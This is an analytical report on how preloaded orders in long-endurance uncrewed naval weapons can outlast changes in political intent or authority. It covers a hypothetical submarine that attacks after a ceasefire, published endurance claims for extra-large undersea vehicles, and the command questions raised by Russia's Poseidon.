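# Stale orders in long-endurance autonomous weapons at sea

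## What does it mean for a weapon's orders to go stale?

Some uncrewed weapons can stay at sea for weeks without contact with the people who sent them. Until a new message arrives, they act on preloaded intent, meaning the targets, limits and conditions that commanders set before the weapon leaves. A war can end or a government can fall in that time. Orders are stale when the current political authority (the person or body lawfully entitled to decide on the use of force) would no longer give them, but word of the change has not reached the force or weapon that still holds them.

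Suppose State A is at war with State B and sends out an armed, uncrewed submarine. Its orders are to attack any State B warship inside a marked area of sea until day 30. The submarine comes up every ten days to receive messages, so its contact interval (T), the time between chances to receive new orders, is ten days.

| Day | On land | At sea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The president of State A approves the mission. | The vessel leaves port. |
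| 10 | The war goes on, and headquarters confirms the orders. | The vessel receives the confirmation and dives. |
| 12 | The two states sign a ceasefire that takes effect at once. | The orders on board stay as they were. |
| 16 | The ceasefire holds. | A frigate of State B crosses the marked area on its way home. |
| 20 | Headquarters transmits a recall. | The vessel comes up and receives it. |

The orders are stale from day 12 to day 20. On day 16 the software checks the frigate against its instructions. The frigate is a State B warship, it is inside the area, and day 30 has not come. Every check passes, so the vessel attacks a ship that State A promised four days earlier to leave alone. The sensors identified the frigate correctly, nothing else malfunctioned, and the president had every right to approve the mission on day 0. If the two states had signed on day 19 instead of day 12, the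 orders would have been stale for one day instead of eight.

### Facts, intent and authority

Orders most often go out of date in a familiar way: the target moves. Suppose that State B's ships leave the marked area on day 11 and the war continues. State A still wants them sunk, but the vessel is now patrolling empty water. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar case on land. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander's wishes haven't changed, but the facts have, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a hunt for single tanks.

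With the ceasefire, the government's intent has changed. The frigate is the same ship in the same place, but the government no longer wants it attacked.

The authority behind an order can also change. Suppose there is no ceasefire, but on day 14 the president who approved the mission loses office. The successor may want the attack just as much, or may not yet know that the vessel exists. The order could still match the new president's wishes but rest on a decision by someone who no longer has the power to make it. A change of authority often brings a change of intent, since new governments sometimes come to power by promising to end a war, but either can happen alone.

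A stale order, as used here, is one that fails because the intent or authority behind it has changed. Orders can also fail because the facts have changed, but engineers can work on that problem with better sensors and navigation. A weapon's sensors can register that a ship is no longer where the weapon looks for it, but they cannot pick up a decision signed in a capital city, because the signature leaves no trace in the water.

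### What the vessel carries

Preloaded intent combines things that militaries normally keep in separate documents. An operation order assigns the mission, and rules of engagement limit the use of force. Under the US definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* reproduces for military lawyers, these rules are directives on the circumstances and limits within which American forces will start or continue combat. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) stress in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a guide for any country's forces, that such rules do not assign missions. In the invented case, "attack warships of State B" is the mission, and "only inside the marked area" is the kind of limit found in rules of engagement.

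According to Cole and colleagues, the rules typically combine the law of armed conflict with tactical considerations and political guidance. The law changes slowly, but political guidance can change overnight, so Cole and colleagues want commanders to keep the rules under continuous review. A commander who is unsure whether a rule still fits must ask for clarification at once. Higher command can also hold some rules back, so that a unit may use them only with specific approval from a named superior, perhaps for one occasion or for a fixed period. All of this requires a working communications link to headquarters. The invented submarine has no such link between contacts, so on day 16 it still has the rules as they stood on day 10.

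Armies have an older remedy for lost communications, called commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) follows Australian doctrine in describing it as a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, which lets subordinates act sensibly when no further orders come. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, proposed a version for drones in *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The operator would load a list of key tasks before launch, and the drone would follow them if jamming cut its link. In his example, a reconnaissance drone searches preset areas in order, finds a listed target, and then flies back towards its operator until the link returns and it can report. Corbett also wrote that the autonomous systems then in use followed rigid mission plans and could not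 revise their tasks without human input.

Commander's intent helps a subordinate find another way to reach a goal when the original plan no longer works, but it helps much less when the goal no longer applies. A subordinate who knew that State A was sinking ships to force State B to negotiate could work out that a ceasefire made the next sinking pointless, but only after learning of the ceasefire.

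### Choosing a target and losing contact

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flotilla, but not a general class or type of target. The invented submarine is therefore autonomous, because "any warship of State B" is a class and the software picks the ship. If the same submarine were given the coordinates of one pier instead, it would be a weapon that goes to a fixed target, which a person chose before it left. Just Security similarly notes that some existing drones have the technical means to act alone, but militaries choose to keep a human decision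 in the sequence.

Orders go stale differently for weapons sent against fixed targets and weapons that select their own. A pier stays where it is, so the facts behind an order to attack it tend to last, though a ship moored there may leave. A weapon that selects its own targets can search for a ship that has moved, but this ability does not stop it from attacking after a ceasefire. If anything, it is more dangerous then than a fixed-target weapon, because it can keep finding new targets for as long as its energy, munitions and orders last.

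Loss of communication means that no new order can get through, whatever the reason. On land the reason is often jamming. The Department of Defense lists degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, along with software errors and enemy decoys. "Failure" is not quite the right description for a submerged vessel, because its silence is planned. Staying deep and quiet keeps it hidden, and contact puts some of that concealment at risk. Communication can also end because the controlling ship is lost. In October 2026 an American carrier strike group deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for the US Navy. Alix Valenti asked in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) what happens to such craft if the enemy sinks the ship that controls them.

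The case for relying on human judgment made before deployment weakens as the mission lengthens. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that the phrase human "in the loop" wrongly implies constant oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. It says that people exercise judgment when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon, and that the prospect of unreliable communications in the Pacific makes autonomy more necessary. This is a fair account of a missile that flies for ten minutes, since hardly any government changes its mind in that time. But the president judged the world as it was on day 0, and by day 16 the vessel is acting on that judgment in circumstances the president never considered.

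### What a crew can do

A submarine's crew can also have stale orders, but they can discover the problem without an official message. On day 13, a radio operator with an antenna up might hear a civilian news broadcast about the ceasefire, a week before the recall. On day 16, the captain might notice that the frigate has its lights on and is making no effort to avoid attack, and begin to doubt the order. The captain can then break radio silence and ask, or let the frigate pass. If the war is still on, letting it pass means that State A misses one target.

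Military doctrine partly anticipates that orders will go stale. Hepworth and colleagues describe "disciplined initiative" as a subordinate's duty to act independently within the commander's intent. Drawing partly on a 2020 assessment, they judge that machines cannot take part in mutual trust between commander and subordinate, and that intent and initiative carry over to machines only in some contexts. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation is often brittle and lacks the human ability to react to events in their broader context. They are referring mainly to older software that follows if-then rules, which works well in predictable settings and poorly in new ones. A ceasefire is a new situation for such software unless someone has written a rule for it and given the vessel a way to detect it.

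Newer AI narrows the gap between crewed and uncrewed vessels. A language model on board could transcribe a news broadcast and infer that the war had ended. Its designers would have to decide how much to trust a broadcast that State B might have faked, as a human captain would. So a crew's advantage depends partly on what navies choose to install and permit. A crew already has general knowledge and habitually questions whether things make sense, but someone has to decide in advance that an uncrewed vessel's software should look for signs of peace, and what it should do if it finds them.

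People are also unreliable at interpreting events. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes an example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had air support and working radios, and all the information he received agreed.

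Ramos still wants humans to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but he grants that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean. The concession is reasonable, but it concerns only telling a target from a bystander, which is easier among a few ships than in a city street. His own mistake was also of that kind, because he misread the facts while his orders still stood. An empty sea makes the frigate easier to recognise, but it doesn't help a weapon find out about the ceasefire.

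### What software can check

Commanders can load conditions along with targets, and some conditions are easy for software to test. In *Morpheus* (2022), an account of a small unarmed underwater vehicle, a mission manager gives control to the autonomous steering software only for a period that the operator sets before launch. When that period ends, the manager starts a routine that ends the mission. It also enforces limits on depth and battery voltage. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, applies a similar idea to weapons, making each permission (to navigate, to track, to attack) depend on evidence that the software must keep checking, such as the health of the sensors and the age of the data. If the evidence for attacking degrades, the weapon loses that permission at once but may keep navigating and sensing, or return to a set place. One good reading should not be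 enough to restore the permission to attack.

Legal writers have suggested building the same limits into the orders themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a mission plan into a legal instrument that software evaluates before each act, with authority that lapses at preset limits while the system is out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues also describe researcher Kate Devitt's proposal for "advanced control directives", modelled on patients' advance statements of the treatment they would want. The comparison is apt, except that a patient's directive takes effect because the patient can no longer communicate. By day 12, the government of State A has changed its mind and can say so, but the vessel cannot receive the message.

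Most of the conditions that software can test on its own are physical, such as time, position, depth or the sound of an engine. Time is the most useful of these for guarding against a change of intent or authority, because political change becomes more likely as the days pass. Suppose State A's planners had added a line to the orders ending the permission to attack five days after the last contact. The permission would have run out on day 15, the frigate would have passed safely on day 16, and the stale orders would have been dangerous for three days instead of eight. But if the war goes on, the vessel spends half of every ten-day interval unable to attack ships that its government still wants sunk.

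## Which weapons can operate out of contact for weeks?

Manufacturers say several large uncrewed submarines can stay at sea for weeks, and Boeing advertises months for one of them. Trials have been much shorter. An unarmed Norwegian survey vehicle made the best-documented long voyage, which lasted about two weeks. Among vehicles that companies offer with weapons, the longest voyage with a published duration lasted 100 hours.

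Most of these craft are extra-large uncrewed undersea vehicles, or XLUUVs. The US Navy uses the term for hulls more than 84 inches (2.1 metres) in diameter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023). That is too wide for a Navy submarine to launch, so an XLUUV leaves from a pier and makes the whole journey on its own energy. Manufacturers use the term more loosely.

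Distances in the table are in nautical miles (nmi), each 1.85 kilometres.

| Vehicle | Range claimed | Endurance claimed | Endurance demonstrated | Payload | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (US) | 6,500 nmi | Months | No public figure | Up to 8 tons; mines planned first | Prototypes; future uncertain |
| Dive-XL (US) | Over 2,000 nmi | Weeks | 100 hours, in 2024 | Up to three modules; maker offers torpedoes | US Navy chose it for trials in March 2026 |
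| Ghost Shark (Australia) | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure | Mines, aerial drones, seabed stores | In production |
| HUGIN Endurance (Norway) | 1,200 nmi | 15 days | 1,200 nmi, about two weeks | Survey sonar and cameras | Built and tested |
| Lancet (US and Canada) | 1,400 nmi, as a trial goal | No public figure | None; an older vehicle covered 1,080 nmi | Modular; no weapon named | Prototype; trial due March 2027 |
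| TENGIZ (Turkey) | No public figure | Over 20 days | None reported | Torpedoes, mines and loitering munitions planned | Unveiled May 2026 |
| AJX002 and HSU100 (China) | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure | Not disclosed | Paraded in September 2025 |
| UCUV (France) | No public figure | No public figure | None; trials from 2028 | Undecided | Demonstrator contract signed November 2026 |

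### Claims and trials

Boeing's *XLUUV*, the product page for Orca, advertises "monthslong" missions and a range of 6,500 nautical miles. At three knots, a plausible cruising speed for such a craft, covering that distance would take about 90 days, which is consistent with the advertised mission length. Neither claim is a trial result. The Navy took delivery of a first test vehicle in December 2023, but NAVSEA's announcement, *U.S. Navy Accepts Delivery of First Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (2023), gives no endurance figure.

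The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2022 that Orca was at least three years late and 64% over its original cost estimate. Marine Technology News' *Supersize It* (2025) summarised a later GAO report, which tied continuing delays and rising costs to problems with autonomy, navigation and endurance. The GAO concluded that Orca might never become a program of record, meaning an established programme with its own budget line. The endurance problems are also a reason for some caution about Boeing's range figure.

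Orca also shows that a vehicle on a long mission need not be out of contact the whole time. It runs on batteries recharged by diesel generators, which need air, so it has to come up at intervals during a long voyage and could receive messages each time. Endurance sets an upper limit on the contact interval T, but the actual interval depends on how the vehicle generates its power and on what its commanders choose.

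Dive-XL, built by the American defence company Anduril, runs on electricity alone and doesn't have to surface. Anduril also builds the Australian version, Ghost Shark. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*, gives the range as more than 2,000 nautical miles, and NextGen Defense's *Anduril's Dive-XL autonomous submarine* repeats the claim that the vehicle can stay submerged for weeks. The 2024 voyage lasted 100 hours, a little over four days. *The extra-large AUV*, from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, says the vehicle has already demonstrated a range of 2,000 nautical miles. That can't have been on the 2024 voyage, because it would have required an average speed of 20 knots.

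Anduril's own totals suggest a much slower pace. Naval News' *DIU and U.S. Navy select Anduril for XL-AUV program* reprints a company statement that all of Anduril's undersea vehicles have together travelled 42,355 kilometres in 6,752 hours, an average of about 3.4 knots. At this speed, a 100-hour voyage covers about 340 nautical miles, and 2,000 nautical miles would take nearly 25 days.

In the same March 2026 statement, Anduril claimed the longest demonstration to date by a vehicle of this kind but gave no length. It may well have meant the 2024 voyage, which RINA says Anduril had described as the longest single mission for the class. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Selects Anduril Dive-XL Autonomous Submarine* also presents the 100 hours as the achievement and a fully submerged run of 1,000 nautical miles as the next aim. The Navy selected Dive-XL for the Pentagon's Combat Autonomous Maritime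 Platform (CAMP) project, which seeks a range beyond 1,000 nautical miles. Anduril was to make another long voyage within four months of the contract award.

The strongest evidence comes from HUGIN Endurance, which Kongsberg, its Norwegian maker, rates at up to 15 days and 1,200 nautical miles. Kongsberg's *Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission* describes a 2024 mission over the full rated distance. Ten hours into the dive, the vehicle took a last position fix from a transponder the team had placed beforehand. It then ran without human contact or outside navigation help, at depths between 50 and 3,400 metres. Kongsberg does not give the number of days, but at the 3.3 knots its rating implies, the trip would have taken 15, just enough to count as "multi-week". This is a company's account of its own product, but it is specific, and it shows that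 the vehicle can operate for about two weeks without contact.

Lancet, another CAMP entrant, combines software from the American firm Metron with a hydrogen fuel-cell vehicle from Cellula Robotics of Canada. Ocean News' *Persistence, Reach & Payload Delivery*, a company-written article, reports that an older Cellula vehicle covered 2,000 kilometres in one continuous mission. Lancet's test, due in March 2027, is a 1,400-nautical-mile transit at a depth of more than 200 metres, which would take 19 days at three knots.

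The remaining programmes have demonstrated less. STM's *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle "TENGİZ" to Dominate the Depths* (2026) claims an endurance of more than 20 days for the Turkish vehicle, but the sea trials it mentions were of a smaller relative, the NETA 300. *Naval Group to Build UCUV Underwater Combat Drone Demonstrator for French Navy* (de Saint Victor, 2026) reports that the French builder signed its contract on 3 November 2026 with most of the construction money still unsecured. The final allocation depends on the 2027 presidential election. Naval Group also has an earlier demonstrator, which it funded itself and qualified at sea in 2023.

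China showed the AJX002 and HSU100 at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Analysts of satellite images have also reported crewless craft about 40 metres long near Hainan, in the South China Sea. A hull that size has room for far more fuel or batteries than Orca's, so these craft can probably stay at sea for weeks, but this estimate is based only on their size.

### Energy and speed

The drag on a moving hull grows roughly with the square of its speed. A vehicle that doubles its speed meets twice as much water each second and pushes it aside twice as fast, so the drag is four times as great. Propulsion power is drag multiplied by speed, so it rises eightfold. Power therefore grows roughly with the cube of speed, but not exactly, because propeller efficiency and the flow around the hull also change.

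Computers, sensors and navigation equipment use power even when the vehicle is still. Engineers call this the hotel load. If H is the hotel load, v the speed and k a constant for the particular hull and propeller, then:

- total power = H + kv³
- endurance = E / (H + kv³), where E is the stored energy
- range = v × endurance

A hypothetical vehicle with a 360-kilowatt-hour battery uses 400 watts for its hotel load and another 600 watts to move at 3.33 knots. It therefore draws one kilowatt in total and runs for 360 hours. The wattages are made up, but the result matches HUGIN Endurance's published rating of 15 days and 1,200 nautical miles.

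| Speed | Propulsion power | Total power | Endurance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67 knots | 4,800 W | 5,200 W | 2.9 days | 462 nmi |
| 3.33 knots | 600 W | 1,000 W | 15 days | 1,200 nmi |
| 1.67 knots | 75 W | 475 W | 32 days | 1,263 nmi |
| At rest on the seabed | 0 W | 400 W | 37.5 days | 0 nmi |

Halving the speed from 3.33 knots adds only 5% to the distance but more than doubles the time at sea. (The greatest range, about 1,390 nautical miles, comes at 2.3 knots, where propulsion takes half as much power as the hotel load.) Range figures therefore understate the problem of stale orders. A vehicle that patrols slowly can operate on the same orders for a month, using a battery that would last three days at high speed.

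The cube rule is also a reason not to multiply a maker's best speed and endurance figures. STM lists an endurance of more than 20 days and a speed of more than 8 knots for TENGIZ. Multiplying these would give a range of over 3,800 nautical miles, but STM does not claim that range, and the endurance figure is almost certainly for a much lower speed.

Storing more energy would increase every endurance figure in the table. Hydrogen fuel cells can store more energy for their weight than batteries, and diesel stores even more, but a diesel-powered vehicle has to come up for air. A reactor, like the one on Russia's Poseidon torpedo, would remove the fuel limit almost entirely.

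### Drift and breakdown

Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so it estimates its position by adding up its own movements, and small errors accumulate. Orca uses an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and a Doppler sonar, which measures speed. Kongsberg reported an error of about 0.02% of the distance travelled on the 2024 mission, or roughly 440 metres after 1,200 nautical miles. That is accurate enough to stay inside a marked area tens of miles across.

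Navigation errors may be larger on other voyages. If HUGIN's route looped back towards its start, some of its errors would have cancelled out. A Doppler sonar is also most accurate when it receives an echo from the seabed, and a vehicle cruising high above a deep ocean floor may not get one. The vehicle can correct the drift by rising for a satellite fix, and can collect new orders at the same time. Better navigation removes one reason to come up, so it may lengthen T.

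Mechanical faults are harder to design away, since nobody is aboard to free a valve or dry out a connector. Suppose, for illustration, that serious faults occur at random, on average once in every 1,000 hours. The chance of completing a voyage of t hours without one is then e^(−t/1000), which is 90% for 100 hours, 70% for 15 days and 12% for 90 days. At that rate, a vehicle could complete most four-day trials and still break down on most three-month missions. For the same reason, Anduril's 6,752 hours across a whole fleet do not show that a single vehicle can complete a long voyage.

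A breakdown does not always make a weapon safer. A dead motor stops the vehicle, but if only the receiver fails, the vehicle can still carry out its existing orders, and a planned ten days out of contact can last for the rest of the mission.

### What the vehicles carry

Ghost Shark is the vehicle most firmly linked to weapons in public sources. In October 2026 the Australian government revealed payloads for it, which Newdick (2026), in *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time*, lists as aerial drones, mines and supplies to leave on the seabed. Sources differ on how far along these payloads are. Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) refers to "development and integration", whereas Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, describes payloads that the navy is fielding.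 The vehicle has moved from prototype to production under an A$1.7 billion programme, according to Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?*. Ghost Fleet Journal (2026), in *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*, rightly cautions that announcing a payload does not prove that it works reliably.

Weapons for Orca and Dive-XL are still only planned or offered. The US Navy told Congress in 2021 that Orca would carry mines first. Anduril has developed small, fast underwater vehicles called Copperhead, and a company executive told the defence publisher Janes in 2025 that Dive-XL can deliver the armed version. Army Recognition reports that one Dive-XL could hold dozens of the smaller Copperheads or several of the larger ones, but that Anduril has not said whether the Navy's award includes any.

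*TENGIZ*, the data sheet from the maker, STM, says only that the vehicle "will be capable" of launching torpedoes. France wants its demonstrator for offensive as well as defensive missions but has not chosen the weapons, and Naval Group expects the choice to affect endurance. Lancet's developers call it a "mission effector", a military term for something that produces an effect on an enemy, but do not name a weapon. HUGIN Endurance, which has the best endurance record, only surveys, so it could do the least harm with stale orders.

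None of the organisations behind these vehicles has publicly shown one finding and attacking a ship by itself, as State A's hypothetical submarine does. A vehicle that carries a mine, torpedo or drone to a preset place and releases it is a nearer prospect. Its orders can go stale in the same way, whether the vehicle or what it releases chooses the target.

### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Most can stay up for minutes or hours. The American company AeroVironment lists an endurance of about 20 minutes for its Switchblade 300 and more than 40 for the larger Switchblade 600. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises up to nine hours for the Harop. Some underwater attack craft have similarly short endurance. Janes reports a range of 10 nautical miles for the Kılıç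 10, a one-way weapon from the Turkish company Aselsan. At five knots, the weapon would cover that distance in two hours.

A government could sign a ceasefire during a munition's nine-hour flight, but this is unlikely on any given day. It is more likely to sign one before the munition hits if the launcher has already been out of contact for much longer, because the age of the orders on impact is the flight time plus the time since the launcher last received instructions. If State A's submarine last heard from headquarters on day 10 and launches a munition on day 16 for a one-hour flight, the orders are six days and one hour old when it hits. If a crewed destroyer with a working radio launched the same munition, the orders would be little more than an hour old.

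Both Turkey and Australia are developing hardware that would allow such long delays. STM intends TENGIZ to launch ALPAGUT loitering munitions while submerged. Ghost Shark's aerial drones come from the ALTIUS family, according to Ghost Fleet Journal, and some ALTIUS models carry warheads. For the delay to reach weeks, the carrier must also have permission to launch without a fresh order. If it has to contact headquarters before each launch, the orders will be only as old as the munition's flight time. Headquarters could also recall a munition in flight, when its antenna is in the air, even if the carrier below had received nothing for days. This would require a suitable receiver on the munition and no enemy jamming.

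Uncrewed surface ships could also be out of contact for weeks, but this is less likely. The Congressional Research Service describes Navy plans for a large ship with 16 to 32 missile tubes and a medium one that can deploy for weeks. These ships can keep an antenna up the whole time, so they can receive messages even under radio silence. They would be out of contact for weeks only if jamming, damage or the loss of a satellite link cut them off.

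### Dormant payloads on the seabed

A stationary machine can wait far longer than a moving one. If the hypothetical vehicle in the energy example settled on the seabed and cut its hotel load from 400 watts to 20, its battery would last 750 days instead of 37.5. Boeing already advertises Orca for long missions moored on the seabed.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called Upward Falling Payloads in 2013. It wanted containers that could lie on the deep-ocean floor for years until a remote signal activated them. Each system would have a payload such as a small drone or sensor, a pressure-proof "riser" to carry it to the surface, and a communications link to trigger the release. DARPA described the intended uses as non-lethal, including surveillance, deception and rescue. The programme is not publicly known to have produced an operational system.

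If DARPA had put a weapon in such a container, the long wait would not by itself have made its use unauthorised, because someone would have had to decide at the time to send the signal. But the weapon's instructions, such as a target list or search area, could have been years out of date, unchanged since the day a ship laid the container. A payload activated by a timer or its own sensors doesn't need even that recent decision, and many sea mines work this way.

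## How would Russia's Poseidon be commanded after launch?

Poseidon is a Russian uncrewed underwater vehicle, powered by a small nuclear reactor, that is meant to carry a nuclear warhead and is launched from a specially adapted submarine. It is more than 20 metres long and about two metres across, some thirty times the size of an ordinary heavyweight torpedo, according to H. I. Sutton's *Russian Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear-Powered Nuclear-Armed Autonomous Torpedo*. Lemmer's *Poseidon* (2022), a brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, reports that most experts expect a warhead of about two megatons. No public source establishes whether Moscow could contact the vehicle after launch. If it could not, an order to destroy a city might be days out of date when the weapon arrived.

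### From a television slide to sea trials

According to PISM's *Russia's Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, the project became public in 2015, when Russian state television footage of Vladimir Putin meeting military commanders showed a slide about a system called "Status-6". The slide described a weapon for striking economic targets on an enemy's coast and contaminating wide areas for a long time. Lemmer suspects that someone staged the apparently accidental disclosure. Putin announced the weapon himself in March 2018.

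Most of what the Russian government has said since then is hard to check. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had then started for the first time and run "for a certain period of time". He did not give the test's location or any other details, according to Newsday. *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство* (Петров, 2026) quotes Putin telling sailors on 26 July 2026 that the work was in its final stage and Russia was moving towards putting Poseidon on combat duty. The head of the navy, Admiral Alexander Moiseev, said in an interview published the same day that the fleet already had a submarine to carry it, according to Lenta.ru's *Стали известны новые детали о российском «Посейдоне»* (2026). He probably meant Belgorod, a large special-purpose submarine that can hold six Poseidons.

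Neither man said that the weapon was in service, and Russian analysts expect a wait before it is. *Izvestia* published their views in October 2026, and a Chinese version, 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), gives them at length. One of them, Dmitry Kornev, thought that Belgorod would probably complete the full test programme before any Poseidon reached a combat unit. According to the article, the first weapons should be on duty before 2030. Four years earlier, Lemmer had found that both US intelligence and Russian media expected this in 2027.

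Outsiders have mainly observed the ships and buildings around the weapon. Satellite images from 2021 showed its launch tubes at the Severodvinsk naval base on the White Sea. Lemmer reports that US intelligence has counted at least 11 trials. In June 2023 Belgorod left Severodvinsk around the same time as the Akademik Aleksandrov, a support ship linked to Poseidon tests. In *Indications of Imminent Poseidon Test Launch From Submarine Belgorod*, Sutton took this as a sign that a launch was likely.

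The Sevmash shipyard launched Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed from the start to carry Poseidon, on 1 November 2025. Barton and Plunkett (2025) reported in *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* that the defence ministry said only that the submarine would use "robotic systems of various types". Khabarovsk first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, took the date from Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage.

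This is good evidence that the programme is real and expensive. It doesn't confirm that the reactor ran in October 2025, and nobody can tell from a launch tube what receiver or software the weapon has.

### A torpedo with a preset target

Lemmer describes two ways Poseidon might work. In the simpler one, a submarine launches it at a city chosen in advance, and it goes straight there without further communication. Until launch, the submarine's crew can receive new orders and notice that something is wrong. After launch, the contact interval T is the rest of the weapon's life.

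A city does not move, so the danger is that the intent or authority behind the order to attack it changes while Poseidon is on its way. Nilsen gives Poseidon's reported range as 10,000 kilometres, although a reactor could probably take it much further.

| Weapon and speed | Time to cover 10,000 km |
|---|---|
| Poseidon at 130 km/h (70 knots) | 77 hours |
| Poseidon at 110 km/h (about 60 knots) | 91 hours |
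| Poseidon at 56 km/h (30 knots) | 180 hours, or 7.5 days |

A land-based missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States.

Izvestia's article gives a top speed of 60 to 70 knots. StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2026) mentions travel at only 55 km/h (about 30 knots), but this figure has weaker support because the article names no source for it. Still, Lemmer thinks Poseidon might stay below its top speed to make less noise, so a journey of a week is plausible.

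Poseidon's travel time depends as much on its launch position as on its speed. In a 2019 paper on automation and nuclear stability, which covers Poseidon under its older name, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green estimated travel times to New York at 70 knots. The weapon would take more than two days from the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, and about ten hours from near Bermuda, though the submarine carrying it would first have to get there unnoticed.

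Suppose a Russian president orders an attack at noon on a Monday, with missiles and one Poseidon that has 10,000 kilometres to travel. The missiles land before one o'clock. The Poseidon arrives on Friday morning if it travels at 60 knots, or around midnight the following Monday if it travels at 30 knots. By then the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire. The president may be dead, and a successor may want above all to prevent another exchange. The city may be full of refugees, or of Russian diplomats negotiating a peace.

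Even without a nuclear war, power can come into dispute within such a period. Belgorod sailed in June 2023, just before or just after the Wagner mercenary group began its mutiny, though Sutton thought the sailing was probably unrelated. Wagner's fighters marched towards Moscow and turned back after about a day. A Poseidon on a 91-hour journey could have left before the mutiny began and still been travelling well after it ended.

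Poseidon's expected role makes this worse. In Вести.ru's *Военэксперт объяснил, почему торпеды "Посейдон" вызывают страх у стран Запада*, the Russian analyst Alexei Leonkov says Russia would use it after an exchange of nuclear strikes. Lemmer describes it as a weapon of revenge, since it could arrive days after the exchange was over. During those days, a government would be unusually likely to change its intentions or to collapse.

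The defence ministry has also described an anti-ship role, which would need a different kind of command. An aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots could cover 2,700 nautical miles in 91 hours, so a preset position would be useless. Lemmer notes that Poseidon would have to receive updates from headquarters or follow the ships by listening for them, and could hardly do either without risking detection. If Russia built a radio link to send Poseidon a carrier's position, the same link could in principle carry a recall order.

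### A weapon that waits for a signal

In Lemmer's other version, Poseidon roams the oceans for months, in regular contact with Russian command, until it receives an order to attack. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, described something similar to Izvestia in October 2026. Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean, he said, then "come alive" on a signal and begin its task, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026). He argued that an enemy would find it almost impossible to detect.

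There have also been rumours of a version called Skif that would wait on the seabed. It would not depend on a submarine that an enemy could track and sink, but Lemmer explains that Russia would need special surface ships to lay and retrieve it. The Akademik Aleksandrov may be able to do this. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bars Russia from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, so Moscow would have a legal as well as a military reason not to confirm that Skif exists.

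A Poseidon is under positive control if it attacks only after it receives a current, affirmative order. That order can be much more recent than one given at launch. If the weapon waits 1,000 kilometres from its target, it needs about nine hours to get there at 110 km/h. Even after six months at sea, it could strike on a more recent decision than a Poseidon that left Russian waters three days earlier with orders to attack.

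The target could still be out of date, as with DARPA's seabed containers. If the signal means only "go", the weapon heads for whichever city someone chose before it left port. Headquarters could avoid this by sending the target with the order, but the message would be longer and harder to deliver under water.

Positive control also conflicts with the purpose of a revenge weapon. If an enemy destroyed Russia's leaders and transmitters, the waiting Poseidons would be left without an order to attack. A government that feared this could program them to treat a long silence as permission to attack, an idea related to Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation if the leadership was dead. A broken receiver could then cause a Poseidon to attack under orders that were months old.

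The public evidence fits a torpedo better than a weapon that waits at sea for orders. Boltenkov is a commentator and was not announcing official policy. Putin has described only one reactor run and did not say how long it lasted, which is far from proof that a reactor can sit unattended for months and then start on command. Sutton has asked why Russia would build a new class of submarines for Poseidon if it could launch the weapon from a pier at a naval base. Izvestia's experts expect the navy to keep at least one of these submarines at sea at all times, which suggests that the weapons would wait on board, with a crew.

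### Could Moscow recall it?

Lemmer lists recall among the key questions about Poseidon but does not answer it. Horowitz and colleagues consider both possibilities. If Moscow cannot recall the weapon, its negotiators may be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike is already on its way to the other side's coast. They could warn the Americans but could not promise to stop the attack. If Moscow can recall the weapon, the recall may still fail, especially since radio works poorly under water. A link for receiving the recall would also give hackers a possible way in. Cutting that link would close off some routes for hacking, but then nobody could stop the weapon.

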